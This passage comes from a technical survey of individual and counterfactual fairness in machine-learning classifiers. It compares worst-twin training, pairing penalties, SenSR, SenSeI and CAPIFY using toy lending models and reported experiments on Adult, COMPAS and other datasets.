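If gender, education and income had no effect on one another, the twin would be at distance 0 and the change in talent would move the man by 0.05, so the ordinary distance would work. When they do affect one another, a distance has to be based on the noise terms to give the same results.

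### Neither kind of robustness implies the other

In the toy lending model, twins are 2 apart in $X_1$ and 1 apart in $X_2$. Leaving aside the column for $A$, the straight-line distance between them is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. For a linear score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the largest change within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and the change from the twin with $A = 0$ to the twin with $A = 1$ are

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2w_1 - w_2.$$

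Training on the ball therefore encourages small weights, while training on twins encourages weights whose effects cancel, even if the weights are large.

| Score | Largest change, radius 0.05 | Largest change, radius 2.24 | Difference between twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.071 | 3.16 | 1 |
| $x_1 + 2x_2$ | 0.112 | 5.00 | 0 |

The two methods still differ when the ball is large enough to reach the twin. If the applicant at $(0, 0)$, who scores 0 on $x_1 + x_2$, defaulted, her log loss is 0.69 as recorded and at most 0.73 within the small ball. Her twin scores 1, for a loss of 1.31, so the small ball captures very little of the effect of sex. Within the large ball, her score ranges from −3.16 to 3.16, her chance of repayment ranges from 4% to 96%, and her worst loss is 3.20. A shift of 3.16 is almost three standard deviations of the score across all applicants, so a classifier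 that had to withstand it could do little to tell good risks from bad ones.

The same independence holds for decisions. The table below compares four lending rules by their twin flip rate and by the share of applicants whose decision could change if $X_1$ and $X_2$ moved by a total distance of at most 0.05.

| Approve an applicant if | Twin flip rate | Decisions that a small change can reverse |
|---|---|---|
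| $A = 1$ | 100% | 0% |
| $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ | 34.1% | 4.5% |
| $x_1 + 2x_2 > 0$ | 0% | 4.0% |
| $U_2$ is in an approved strip | 0% | 100% |

The top rule is pure discrimination, yet no small change to income or savings alters its decisions. Under the bottom rule, the bank calculates $U_2 = x_1 + x_2 - a$, divides its range into strips 0.1 wide and approves every other strip. Twins have the same $U_2$, so they get the same decision. But everyone is within 0.05 of the edge of a strip, and a small change can move $U_2$ by up to 0.071, so it can reverse any decision. No bank would lend this way, but the two rules prove that neither treating twins alike nor being robust to small changes implies the other.

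The middle rows also show why the size of a change in score can mislead. Small changes move $x_1 + 2x_2$ further than $x_1 + x_2$, but the values of $x_1 + 2x_2$ are more spread out, so slightly fewer applicants are close enough to the cutoff for such a change to move them across it.

Ehyaei and colleagues show that when the classifier and the causal model are both linear, the people with a twin who gets a different decision lie in a strip along the decision boundary. For the rule $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, these are the applicants with $A = 0$ who score between −1 and 0 and those with $A = 1$ who score between 0 and 1. Each group's strip is 0.71 wide and lies on one side of the boundary, whereas changes of up to 0.05 affect a strip 0.05 wide on each side.

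The strip for twins disappears when their scores are equal. A classifier can give twins equal scores while using features that the attribute affects, for example with the score $x_1 + 2x_2$, although Ehyaei and colleagues say this is impossible.

Results on real data also suggest that robustness to small changes does little to make predictions consistent between twins. In Ehyaei and colleagues' experiments on the Adult dataset, 18% of people had a twin with a different prediction after adversarial training, the same share as after ordinary training. Some methods therefore combine the twin set with the set of small perturbations.

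### Pixel budgets and edited faces

The contrast is sharper for images. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255 and an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8. Removing a dark beard might raise some pixels from 40 to 180, a change of 140. A ball of radius 140 would include that edit, but it would also include a uniform grey square of brightness 128, because no pixel can be more than 128 away from that value. The grey square would then be in every photograph's uncertainty set, and no classifier could label it correctly for all of them.

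The pixel budget also lets each pixel vary independently, so a typical image in the ball looks like the original with faint noise. A believable twin needs coordinated changes to some features and no changes to the rest, and the annotators for Jung and colleagues checked for this.

Other researchers also limit edits by specifying what may change. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses an editing model with the same instructions for every photograph, varying only the target race and gender. The instructions are to keep the background, camera angle, pose, clothing, expression and approximate age, and to make only subtle changes to the face. The study then shows a vision-language model two versions of one photograph and makes it choose between them on income, education or perceived safety.

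There is also an approach between the two, which keeps a small radius but applies it in a different space. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021) uses a generative model, which can turn a list of numbers $z$ into a picture. The researchers find a direction $a$ in which changing the numbers changes the sensitive attribute, and define the pictures similar to a given one by

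$$S(x) = \{z + t \cdot a : |t| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

This set is a short line instead of a ball. Moving along it can change many pixels at once, but in a coordinated way.

A line of this kind may still not pass through the twins. When Jung and colleagues tested the method on their edited CelebA faces, 9.69% of predictions flipped between twins, compared with 10.26% after ordinary training. Robustness to one version of "the same face with another sex" thus gave little protection against a different version, possibly because the direction found in the generative model did not change the same features as the edits.

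### Twins at distance zero

A distance based on the noise terms is not a metric, because it puts twins at distance zero and a metric allows only identical points to be at distance zero. A function that allows distinct points at distance zero but otherwise behaves like a metric is called a pseudometric. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2023), in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, acknowledge in a footnote that their "causal fair metric" is not strictly a metric for this reason.

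Individual fairness has no difficulty with this, because Dwork and colleagues do not require different people to be at a distance above zero.

As its radius shrinks to zero, an ordinary ball shrinks to the original input, but under a pseudometric that sets the distance between twins to zero, it shrinks to the whole twin set. This requires that changes in other categorical features still count as differences. Worst-twin training is then the same as adversarial training with a radius of zero, under a distance that ignores the sensitive attribute and its effects.

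Merging each twin set into a single point recovers a true metric. In the lending model, these points are the pairs $(U_1, U_2)$. But the classifier may still give twins different scores, so a merged point has no single loss. Assigning it the largest loss among its twins gives the worst-twin loss.

Zero distances cause more trouble in distributionally robust optimisation, where the worst case is a whole distribution of people. Suppose that moving a person from $v$ to $v'$ costs $c(v, v')$, and that the average cost may not exceed $\rho$. Searching all the distributions within this budget looks impossible, but a duality theorem reduces the problem to a search for one number:

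$$\sup_{Q:\, W_c(P, Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(v)] \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{v'} \big(\ell(v') - \lambda c(v, v')\big)\Big] \Big\}.$$

$P$ is the observed distribution, $Q$ is an alternative, and $W_c$ is the lowest average cost of turning $P$ into $Q$ while the label stays fixed. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty on movement. For a fixed $\lambda$, one can find the worst position for each person separately.

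Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove a version of this theorem on the assumption that $c(x, y) = 0$ if and only if $x = y$. Twins violate this assumption, but the general duality formula can still handle them. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, assume only that $c(x, x) = 0$, along with technical conditions that make the averages well defined. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) also allows $c(x, y) = 0$ for distinct points. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that twins make a new duality theorem necessary for causal fairness, though their version does add an explicit maximum over twins inside the formula.

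The more important difference is at $\rho = 0$. Blanchet and Murthy describe a radius of zero as "no ambiguity", because under their assumption it contains only the observed distribution. If the distance between twins is zero, the worst distribution within that radius can place each person at their worst twin. The applicant at $(0, 0)$ who defaulted then contributes a loss of 1.31 instead of 0.69.

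This affects the theorems in which the robust loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty that grows with the radius. For twins, the worst-twin loss has to replace the ordinary loss, and Ehyaei and colleagues derive versions of the theorems with this change.

Zhang and colleagues give a condition under which the robust loss falls smoothly to the ordinary loss as the radius shrinks. The condition is that moving a person raises the loss by at most a continuous function of the cost that is zero at zero cost. Moving a person to a twin has zero cost, so no twin may have a larger loss than the recorded person. A classifier that met the condition for everyone would have a worst-twin loss equal to its ordinary loss.

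## Training procedures

Once the twins exist, training on the worst of them takes only a small change to an ordinary training program. The twins depend on the causal model and not on the classifier, so the program can compute them all before training starts. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of people and look up their twins.
2. Compute the loss on every member of each twin set, using the recorded person's label throughout.
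3. Keep the largest loss for each person.
4. Average these losses over the batch and move the parameters $\theta$ a small distance in the direction that lowers the average fastest.

If one twin has strictly the largest loss, it still has the largest loss after a small enough change in $\theta$. The gradient of the maximum loss is therefore the gradient of that twin's loss. The program has to find the worst twin again at every step, because each update can make a different twin the worst.

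In the pair of twins with scores −0.5 and 0.5, the twin at −0.5 has the larger loss if the recorded person repaid, so the step raises that score. If the person defaulted, the twin at 0.5 has the larger loss, and the step lowers that score. Half of the people with these noise terms repay, so a flexible model's two scores move towards each other. Once they meet, a step of fixed size can carry them past each other, so the step size should shrink during training.

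### Forty versions of one person

The number of versions multiplies when a bank protects several attributes at once. With 2 sexes, 5 ethnic groups and 4 age bands, there are 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 versions of each person, the recorded one and 39 twins. A table of 50,000 applicants grows to two million rows.

Computing time grows more slowly than the number of versions. If computing a loss takes one unit of time, computing its gradient takes roughly two, so ordinary training takes about three units per person. Worst-twin training computes a loss for every version but a gradient only for the worst one. It therefore takes about four units with two versions and 42 with 40 versions, or 14 times as long as ordinary training. Averaging the loss over all 40 would take about 120 units, because every version contributes to the gradient.

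One shortcut is to change a single attribute at a time, which leaves 9 versions instead of 40. If no single change altered the classifier's score for any possible person, all 40 versions would get the same score. In practice, small gaps can add up, so three changes that each move the score by 0.3 could together move it by 0.9.

Another shortcut is to draw one random twin per person at each step, as Garg and colleagues and Grari and colleagues do. This works well for methods that average over twins, because the random choices even out over many steps, but badly for methods that use the maximum, because a random draw from 39 twins has only a 1 in 39 chance of picking the worst one.

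### Maximum, average or penalty

The same twins can enter training in three ways. Let $K$ be the number of versions of each person and $s(v)$ the classifier's score for input $v$. Person $i$ then contributes one of the following:

$$\text{maximum:}\quad \max_{a}\, \ell\big(v_i^{(a)}, y_i, \theta\big)$$

$$\text{average:}\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a} \ell\big(v_i^{(a)}, y_i, \theta\big)$$

$$\text{pairing penalty:}\quad \ell(v_i, y_i, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{a \neq a_i} \big|s(v_i) - s\big(v_i^{(a)}\big)\big|$$

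Training on the average loss over counterfactual twins is data augmentation in which each twin keeps the original example's label. The pairing penalty, which penalises the gap between the classifier's outputs for an example and its twin, is the one Garg and colleagues used for toxic comments, though other versions square the gap.

For the pair in the running example, if the recorded person repaid, the maximum loss is 0.974 and the average loss is 0.724. The two scores differ by 1, so the pairing penalty adds $\lambda$ to the recorded person's loss.

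The three methods differ most when the model is too simple to treat twins alike and still be useful. Suppose again that the bank can only fit $w(x_1 + x_2) + b$ in the toy model, so that twins' scores are always $w$ apart. Minimising each objective over the whole population gives these gaps:

| Training method | Gap between twins' scores |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 |
| Average over twins | 0.73 |
| Pairing, absolute gap, λ = 0.1 | 0.5 |
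| Pairing, squared gap, λ = 1 | 0.1 |
| Pairing, absolute gap, λ = 0.25 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0 |

Averaging the loss over twins removes only about a quarter of the gap. An absolute penalty has the same gradient for large and small gaps, so it closes the gap completely once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.24. The gradient of a squared penalty shrinks with the gap, so no finite $\lambda$ closes it completely. With a flexible model, an absolute penalty needs a $\lambda$ of only about 0.06 to equalise every pair of twins in the toy world, and it then gives the same predictor as training on the worst loss over twins.

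The worst-twin loss has no $\lambda$ to set, which is convenient for a bank that doesn't know what value to choose. If the bank wants a looser trade-off, it has to change the objective, for example by mixing in the ordinary loss.

When averaging and the maximum lead to the same predictor, averaging may take longer to reach it. With a flexible model and the running pair, a step on the maximum brings the two scores together about five times as fast as a step of the same size on the average. If training stops early, augmentation may leave a gap between the scores that more training would have closed.

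Zhou and colleagues also use augmentation, but they obtain equal treatment by averaging a trained classifier's predictions for a person and their twin. A classifier trained only on real people can be unreliable for generated twins, which may not look quite like real members of the other group, so Zhou and colleagues add the twins to the training data. On simulated law school records, this gave a lower error than two earlier methods at the same level of unequal treatment.

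A badly generated twin does the most damage when training uses the maximum loss. Suppose one of a person's 40 versions should score 0.5, but a mistake in the equations gives it a score of 2.5. If the person defaulted, that version's loss rises from 0.974 to 2.579. If no other version has a loss above 0.974, the maximum rises by 1.6, while the average rises by only 0.04. If the person repaid, the mistake lowers that version's loss, and the maximum is unlikely to change. Worst-twin training is therefore affected mainly by mistakes that raise a twin's loss on the recorded label.

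### Searching over ages

A continuous attribute such as age has infinitely many values, so nobody can list the whole twin set. If the causal model and the classifier are both linear, it is enough to check the two ends of the age range, because the score changes steadily with age and the worst twin is always at one end. In other models the worst age could be anywhere in the range.

Grari and colleagues first tried drawing ages at random, with every age in the range equally likely. They did not draw from the ages in the data because rare ages would seldom be chosen. But the classifier may already treat the twins alike at most of the randomly drawn ages, so their second method trains another neural network, the sampler, to find ages where the classifier treats the twins differently.

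The sampler receives a person's code $u$, the generator's estimate of their noise terms, and outputs a mean and a spread for the ages to try. Training alternates between two kinds of step. One adjusts the sampler's parameters $\phi$ to make the difference in predictions larger, and the other adjusts the predictor $h_\theta$ to make the whole objective smaller:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim P_\phi(a \mid u_i)}\big[\big(h_\theta(\tilde{x}_i) - h_\theta(x_i')\big)^2\big] \Big).$$

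Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the generator's copy of the recorded person, and $x_i'$ is the twin with attribute value $a'$. Early in training, the sampler drew mostly much lower ages for one 75-year-old driver, where the predictions differed most, and hardly any near 75.

The table shows the average squared difference between the prediction for a person (or a local area, in the first two rows) and the predictions for 1,000 twins. Grari and colleagues used twins from their own generator in every row except the last.

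| Dataset and sensitive attribute | No penalty | Uniform sampling | Trained sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census, share of women in an area | 0.0615 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| Crime, share of an ethnic group in an area | 0.7412 | 0.0154 | 0.0076 |
| Simulated insurer, policyholder's age | 0.2490 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| The same insurer, measured on true twins | 1.1248 | 0.2013 | 0.2000 |

On the Crime data, the sampler halved the difference that uniform sampling had left. It also gave a slightly lower prediction error (0.445 against 0.452), though ordinary training did better, at 0.412. The sampler had little effect elsewhere. For the simulated insurer, the difference on true twins after training with the sampler was about 150 times the difference on generated ones. This suggests that most of the remaining unfairness came from errors in the generated twins rather than from the choice of ages.

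All of these tests used a single attribute, whose one-dimensional range is easy to cover with random draws. Grari and colleagues expect the sampler to help more when several continuous attributes vary together, but they did not test this. The sampler searches for the largest difference in predictions instead of the largest loss, so the method is not quite worst-twin training. Searching for the largest loss would give an approximate worst-twin method for continuous attributes.

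For attributes with two values, Grari and colleagues penalise the squared difference in log-odds between a person and their twin. On Adult, this reduced the average penalty from 0.0114 to 0.0002, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.7%. On COMPAS, the penalty fell from 0.0118 to 0.0001 and accuracy from 67.1% to 66.7%. Both results come from generated twins, so they may be as optimistic as the insurer's results.

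### A maximum over generators

Ma and colleagues take a maximum too, but over ten generators instead of over a person's twins. Let $X$ be the features that the sensitive attribute does not affect, $M$ the features that it may affect, and $\hat{M}_j$ the twin's version of $M$ according to generator $j$. They train the predictor $h$ to minimise

$$\text{ordinary loss} \; + \; \lambda \max_{j = 1, \dots, 10} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\big(h(X, M) - h(X, \hat{M}_j)\big)^2\big].$$

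When the attribute has more than two values, the penalty averages over the twins. If a classifier gave 38 of a person's 39 twins the same prediction as the person and gave the last a prediction 0.5 lower, the average squared gap would be only 0.006.

The predictor does not receive the sensitive attribute $A$. Ma and colleagues argue that including it could only make the predictions less fair, but in the toy model the most accurate fair score uses $A$ to remove its effects. Leaving out the attribute may still be sensible for legal reasons, but it can reduce accuracy.

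Ma and colleagues also bound how unequally the predictor can treat true twins. The preprint's formula omits some constants, and a correct version is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(X, M) - h(X, M'))^2\big] \;\le\; 2C^2\, \mathbb{E}\lVert M' - \hat{M}\rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h(X, M) - h(X, \hat{M}))^2\big],$$

where $M'$ belongs to the true twin and $C$ limits how fast predictions can change with the features. The last term is twice the penalty, which training can reduce. The other depends on how far the generated twin is from the true one, and no amount of fairness training removes it. A smoother classifier, with a smaller $C$, is less sensitive to bad twins.

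In simulations, where Ma and colleagues could measure that distance, the generator learned most of the change. On a scale where leaving the features unchanged gives an error of 1, the generated twins had an error of 0.14 on fully synthetic data, and 0.05 and 0.08 on two simulations based on law school records.

Ma and colleagues compared their predictor with the official risk score on the real COMPAS data. The official score wrongly classed 42.0% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk, while the predictor wrongly classed 35.2%. The predictor had higher overall accuracy (67.5%, compared with 66.4%), but it missed more of the reoffenders (30.3%, compared with 26.9%). The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the official score comes from a different model. A network trained on the same data with $\lambda = 0$ would have been a better baseline.

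### Comparable people under a learned distance

Before this, Yurochkin and co-authors had developed two methods that need neither a causal model nor a list of twins. They require a "fair distance", which is small between people whom a decision-maker should treat alike, and search for the worst person nearby. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, call their method SenSR. It is a form of distributionally robust optimisation with the label fixed. Each step searches for the input

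$$x_i^* = \arg\max_{x} \; \ell(x, y_i, \theta) - \lambda\, d(x_i, x)^2$$

and then trains on $x_i^*$ with the original label. If the inputs in a batch move further on average than a set budget, $\lambda$ rises and makes movement more expensive. Otherwise it falls.

The fair distance $d$ is an ordinary distance that leaves out certain sensitive directions, so movement along them adds no distance. On Adult, these directions are the sex column, the race column and the combination of other features that best predicts sex. The search can therefore change a person's race or apparent sex by any amount, but it can make only limited changes to anything else.

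The features that best predict sex are not necessarily the ones that sex changes most. In the toy model, the best linear predictor of $A$ from the other two features is $3x_1 + x_2$, so SenSR would count movement in the direction $(3, 1)$ as zero distance. Twins differ in the direction $(2, -1)$, so they are still 1.58 apart when SenSR ignores movement along $(3, 1)$, compared with 2.24 before. A linear classifier with constant scores along $(3, 1)$ would have to use a multiple of $x_1 - 3x_2$, which differs by 5 between twins. A causal model avoids this mistake because it describes how changing $A$ affects the other features.

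For text, Yurochkin and co-authors find the sensitive directions from groups of examples that should be treated the same, such as people's names or comments that differ in one identity term. In the toy model, applying this method to known pairs of twins would give the right direction. The uncertainty set would then be the whole line through the twins, not just the two points.

On Adult, the researchers changed "husband" to "wife", or the reverse, and checked whether each person's prediction stayed the same. SenSR raised the share of unchanged predictions from 84.8% to 93.4%. For edits to sex and race, the share rose from 86.5% to 98.4%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. Like the bank auditor's test, these tests change only a few columns, so they don't measure how the classifier treats full causal twins.

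In a test on the sentiment of words, Yurochkin and colleagues found a risk in choosing the directions too narrowly. They tried two lists of names, one from a large set of baby names and the other containing exactly the names they would test. Ordinary training gave a gap of 7.01 between racial groups of names, which fell to 0.30 with the baby names and 0.11 with the test names. But on a pair of sentences about getting Italian or Mexican food, the gap was 1.11 with the test names and 0.23 with the baby names. Garg and colleagues' classifiers had a similar weakness on identity terms outside the training list.

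*SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) replaces the worst loss with a penalty. It searches, without using the label, for the nearby input whose output differs most from the output for the person's actual input, and adds this difference to the ordinary loss during training. Yurochkin and Sun argue that SenSR ties fairness to accuracy, whereas a separate penalty lets a user choose the balance between them. The same argument applies to worst-twin training.

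Yurochkin and Sun also compared both methods with the pairing penalty, which uses a random twin. Each comment had up to 50 twins with other identity terms, and the twins of biographies had the pronouns swapped. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Comments: balanced accuracy | Comments: twin flip rate | Biographies: balanced accuracy | Biographies: twin flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
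| Ordinary training | 80.7% | 37.9% | 84.2% | 5.8% |
| Pairing with a random twin | 79.5% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 2.6% |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 27.1% | 84.2% | 2.4% |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 22.7% | 84.3% | 2.3% |

Searching for the worst case did little better than choosing a random twin. On comments, SenSR did worse than pairing and SenSeI beat pairing by one point, but flip rates varied by four or five points between runs. The similar results on biographies are less surprising, because each biography had only one twin and a random choice always found it. None of these methods took the maximum over an explicit list of twins, so the comparison doesn't show whether worst-twin training would have done better.

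A search can find unfair treatment that a fixed list would miss, and it can change comments that contain no listed term. But it may produce an input that no real person or twin could have, and it may stop before reaching the input with the highest loss. Listing the twins avoids both problems if the causal model is right. Ehyaei and colleagues' CAPIFY regulariser combines causal twins with small changes around them.

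### What a certificate adds

Low worst-twin loss on the training data does not guarantee equal treatment of new applicants, because a flexible network might have only memorised the labels. A certificate is a bound on how unfair a trained classifier can be, together with the conditions under which the bound holds.

For a table with a finite set of twins, a bank can check one applicant exactly by computing all 40 decisions and seeing whether they agree. For a whole population, it can run this check on a random sample of people it did not use in training. If none of 1,000 people has a twin with a different decision, the bank can be 95% confident that the twin flip rate in the population is at most 0.3%. This bound needs no assumption about the classifier, but it does assume that future applicants resemble the sample and that the twins are correct.

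SenSR and SenSeI need a different argument, because nobody can list every comparable person. Yurochkin and Sun prove that the unfairness measured on the training data is close to that in the population, for all classifiers of a given kind at once. A user can therefore check the classifier on the same data that trained it. In their bound, the difference between the two is at most

$$\frac{48\big(J + D_X D_Y / \varepsilon\big)}{\sqrt{n}} + D_Y\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/t)}{2n}}$$

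with probability at least $1 - t$. Here $n$ is the number of people, $J$ measures how flexible the classifiers are, $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the largest possible distances between inputs and between outputs, and $\varepsilon$ is the average distance that people may move.

The bound is very loose. If $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the $D_X D_Y$ term alone is $480/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing that term to 0.05 would require data from about 92 million people. The theorem shows that the measurement becomes reliable with enough data, but it gives no useful guarantee for a dataset the size of Adult, which has about 45,000 people.

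The theorem concerns the true worst case, but for a neural network the search may find only a local maximum. The measured unfairness is then too low, and so is any certificate based on it.

Yurochkin and colleagues give a similar guarantee for SenSR. The guarantee bounds how much an auditor could raise the average loss by moving people to comparable positions. Their analysis allows for errors in the learned distance, which add a term that does not shrink as the data grow. More data can therefore make a certificate more precise without correcting a wrong judgement about who is comparable.

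## Widening the set: small changes around every twin

Worst-twin training checks a classifier only at a few exact points, one for each value of the sensitive attribute. The bank that divides $U_2$ into strips passes this check, although a small change can reverse any of its decisions. A bank also can't locate the twins exactly, because applicants round their figures and the equations used to compute the twins are estimates. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore surround each twin with a small neighbourhood and look for the worst loss anywhere in these neighbourhoods.

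### A neighbourhood around each twin

Let $u(v)$ be the noise terms of a person's non-sensitive features. The widened set contains everyone whose noise terms lie within a radius $\Delta$ of that person's, whatever their sensitive attribute:

$$B_\Delta(v) = \{w : \lVert u(w) - u(v)\rVert \le \Delta\} = \bigcup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} N_\Delta\big(v^{(a)}\big).$$

Here $N_\Delta(v^{(a)})$ is the neighbourhood of the twin with attribute value $a$, and everyone in it has that value. Ehyaei and colleagues call the whole set a causal adversarial perturbation. The set is the same for a person and all of their twins, and at radius zero it contains only the twins.

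Other categorical features limit the radius. If the analyst sets the distance between married and single people at 1, a radius of 0.05 does not allow marital status to change. A radius above 1 would add neighbourhoods around versions of the person with a different marital status.

In the toy lending model, shifting the noise terms by $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ moves $X_1$ by $\delta_1$ and $X_2$ by $\delta_2 - \delta_1$. With a radius of 0.05, the neighbourhood of the applicant at $(0, 0)$ is an ellipse about 0.16 long and 0.06 wide, and her twin at $(2, -1)$ has an identical one. The ellipses are tilted because extra income comes with extra borrowing. In the curved model, where $X_2 = A - X_1^2 + U_2$, the applicant's neighbourhood is a circle, but her twin's is an ellipse 0.42 long and 0.02 wide, because a small change in $X_1$ has a much larger effect on $X_2$ at his higher income.

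Ehyaei and colleagues then apply the Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues to this distance. The condition requires equal outputs for twins and lets small changes have only small effects on the output. A yes-or-no rule cannot satisfy this unless it gives everyone the same answer, because two people on either side of a cutoff can be arbitrarily close. So the researchers measure how often a rule fails by the share of people whose set contains somebody with a different decision. For the bank that approves everyone with $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, this share is 37.3% at a radius of 0.05, slightly above its twin flip rate of 34.1%.

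A bank can remove the flips between twins without retraining. Ehyaei and colleagues suggest reversing the decision for every refused person who has an approved twin. In the toy model, the bank would then approve everyone with $U_2 > -1$. The twin flip rate falls to zero and the error rate rises from 29.5% to 33.3%, compared with 31.6% for the best rule that treats twins alike. But the bank has to compute a twin for every new applicant, and small changes can still reverse decisions near the new cutoff.

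### From a search to a sum of penalties

Training on the widened set means finding the largest loss among infinitely many inputs at every step. Ehyaei and colleagues' CAPIFY method replaces most of that search with penalties. The derivation starts by splitting the maximum in two, over the twins and over the neighbourhood of each twin. Within a neighbourhood, it approximates the loss by a straight line, which gives

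$$\max_{w \in B_\Delta(v)} \ell(w, y) \;\le\; \max_{a}\Big\{\ell\big(v^{(a)}, y\big) + \Delta\,\big\lVert\nabla_{u}\,\ell\big(v^{(a)}, y\big)\big\rVert_* + \gamma\big(v^{(a)}\big)\Big\}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_u \ell$ measures how fast the loss changes as the noise terms change. The star marks the dual norm, which is the ordinary length of the gradient when distances are Euclidean. The last term, $\gamma$, is the largest error that the linear approximation makes within the radius. It is small if the loss is nearly linear there.

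CAPIFY separates these parts, gives each its own weight and adds the ordinary loss. Each person contributes

$$\ell(v, y) \;+\; \mu_1 \max_{a}\,\ell\big(v^{(a)}, y\big) \;+\; \mu_2\,\gamma(v) \;+\; \mu_3\,\big\lVert\nabla_u\,\ell(v, y)\big\rVert_*.$$

To save time, the method computes the gradient and $\gamma$ only for the recorded person, on the grounds that the data already contain people with every attribute value. The sum is then no longer a strict bound on that person's worst loss. Computing $\gamma$ still requires a search, but only within one small neighbourhood.

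Ehyaei and colleagues set all the weights to 1, which is more than enough for the twin term. For the pair of twins in the running example, a flexible model trained on the ordinary loss plus $\mu_1$ times the worst-twin loss gives both twins the same score once $\mu_1$ exceeds about 0.24.

A weight of 1 is very large for the gradient term. The bound multiplies the gradient by $\Delta$, so a radius of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.05. If the twin who scores 0.5 on $x_1 + x_2$ repaid, his loss changes by 0.378 for each unit of $U_2$, so the gradient term adds 0.378 to his contribution with a weight of 1 and 0.019 with a weight of 0.05. Across the whole toy population, a weight of 1 penalises any use of the noise terms so heavily that the best linear classifier gives everyone the same score.

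### What CAPIFY achieved

The experiments covered Adult, COMPAS and four simulated datasets, with 100 random seeds each. The simulations were the toy lending model, its curved version, a version in which sex affects neither feature, and a larger loan model with seven variables. Logistic regression was used for the toy model and the version in which sex has no effect on the features, and networks with three hidden layers were used for the rest. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the twin flip rate.

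| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Direct min-max on the widened set | CAPIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80%, 18% | 80%, 18% | 80%, 18% | 78%, 3% |
| COMPAS | 68%, 17% | 68%, 14% | 67%, 10% | 63%, 1% |
| Toy lending model | 68%, 43% | 59%, 90% | 59%, 90% | 62%, 15% |
| Independent features | 72%, 2% | 63%, 28% | 59%, 34% | 72%, 0% |
| Larger loan model | 85%, 35% | 81%, 27% | 67%, 26% | 70%, 22% |
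| Curved model | 71%, 54% | 57%, 53% | 34%, 46% | 45%, 36% |

On the two real datasets, CAPIFY removed most of the flips but lowered accuracy by two points on Adult and five on COMPAS. A classifier can have high accuracy while barely distinguishing between people, so the researchers also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. It fell slightly on Adult, from 0.53 to 0.49, and by more than a quarter on COMPAS, from 0.35 to 0.25.

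The simulated results are weaker. On the curved model, CAPIFY was right 45% of the time. Giving everyone the more common answer would have been right at least half the time, with no flips. On the toy model, CAPIFY reached 62% accuracy with 15% flips, which is hardly more accurate than approving everyone, at 60%. A logistic regression that receives $A$ can represent a better rule, which approves whenever $U_2 > -0.5$ and has 68.4% accuracy and no flips.

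The smoothing terms seem to cause most of the lost accuracy, rather than the twin term. Ehyaei and colleagues also tested a method that has a gradient penalty and a penalty like $\gamma$ but no twins. Its accuracy was close to CAPIFY's on most datasets, including 62% on COMPAS, 69% on the larger loan model and 44% on the curved one. But its twin flip rate on COMPAS was 32%, compared with 1% for CAPIFY. So the twin term accounts for CAPIFY's fairness on COMPAS, and a smaller gradient weight might have preserved more accuracy.

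The smoothing also helped little on the real data. With the sensitive attribute held fixed, a small change could reverse the decision for 4% of people on COMPAS under both ordinary training and CAPIFY. On Adult, the share rose from 4% under ordinary training to 5% under CAPIFY.

### Why direct min-max training did badly

Ehyaei and colleagues tried skipping the penalties and training directly on the largest loss in the widened set. On the toy model, 90% of people ended up with a twin who got a different decision. Training had come nowhere near minimising that loss. Whenever two twins get different decisions, one of the decisions disagrees with the recorded label, so the worst-twin error is at least as high as the twin flip rate. It was therefore at least 90%, compared with 40% for a bank that approves everyone.

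The researchers attribute the poor accuracy to known problems with adversarial training. They also note that the min-max objective can produce strongly curved decision boundaries, which is why CAPIFY penalises curvature. A network can learn a loss surface so uneven that a short search misses the worst input, and training then corrects the wrong points. But this does not explain the poor accuracy of the toy model, where the classifier was a logistic regression and could not learn a curved boundary. With a linear score and a linear causal model, the worst point in each neighbourhood is always on its edge, and a formula gives it exactly.

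On both Adult and the toy model, direct min-max training had the same accuracy and twin flip rate as ordinary adversarial training, which does not use twins. This may be because the search rarely reached the other twin. Listing the twins and searching only around each of them avoids this failure.

Implementation details also seem to matter a lot. In Ehyaei and colleagues' later experiments on the same toy model, adversarial training of a logistic regression gave a twin flip rate of 19% instead of 90%.

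### A budget shared between people

The widened set uses the same small radius for each person. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation instead limits only the average distance moved across the whole population, to at most $\rho$. The usual motive is that past applicants are only a sample, and future ones may come from a somewhat different distribution.

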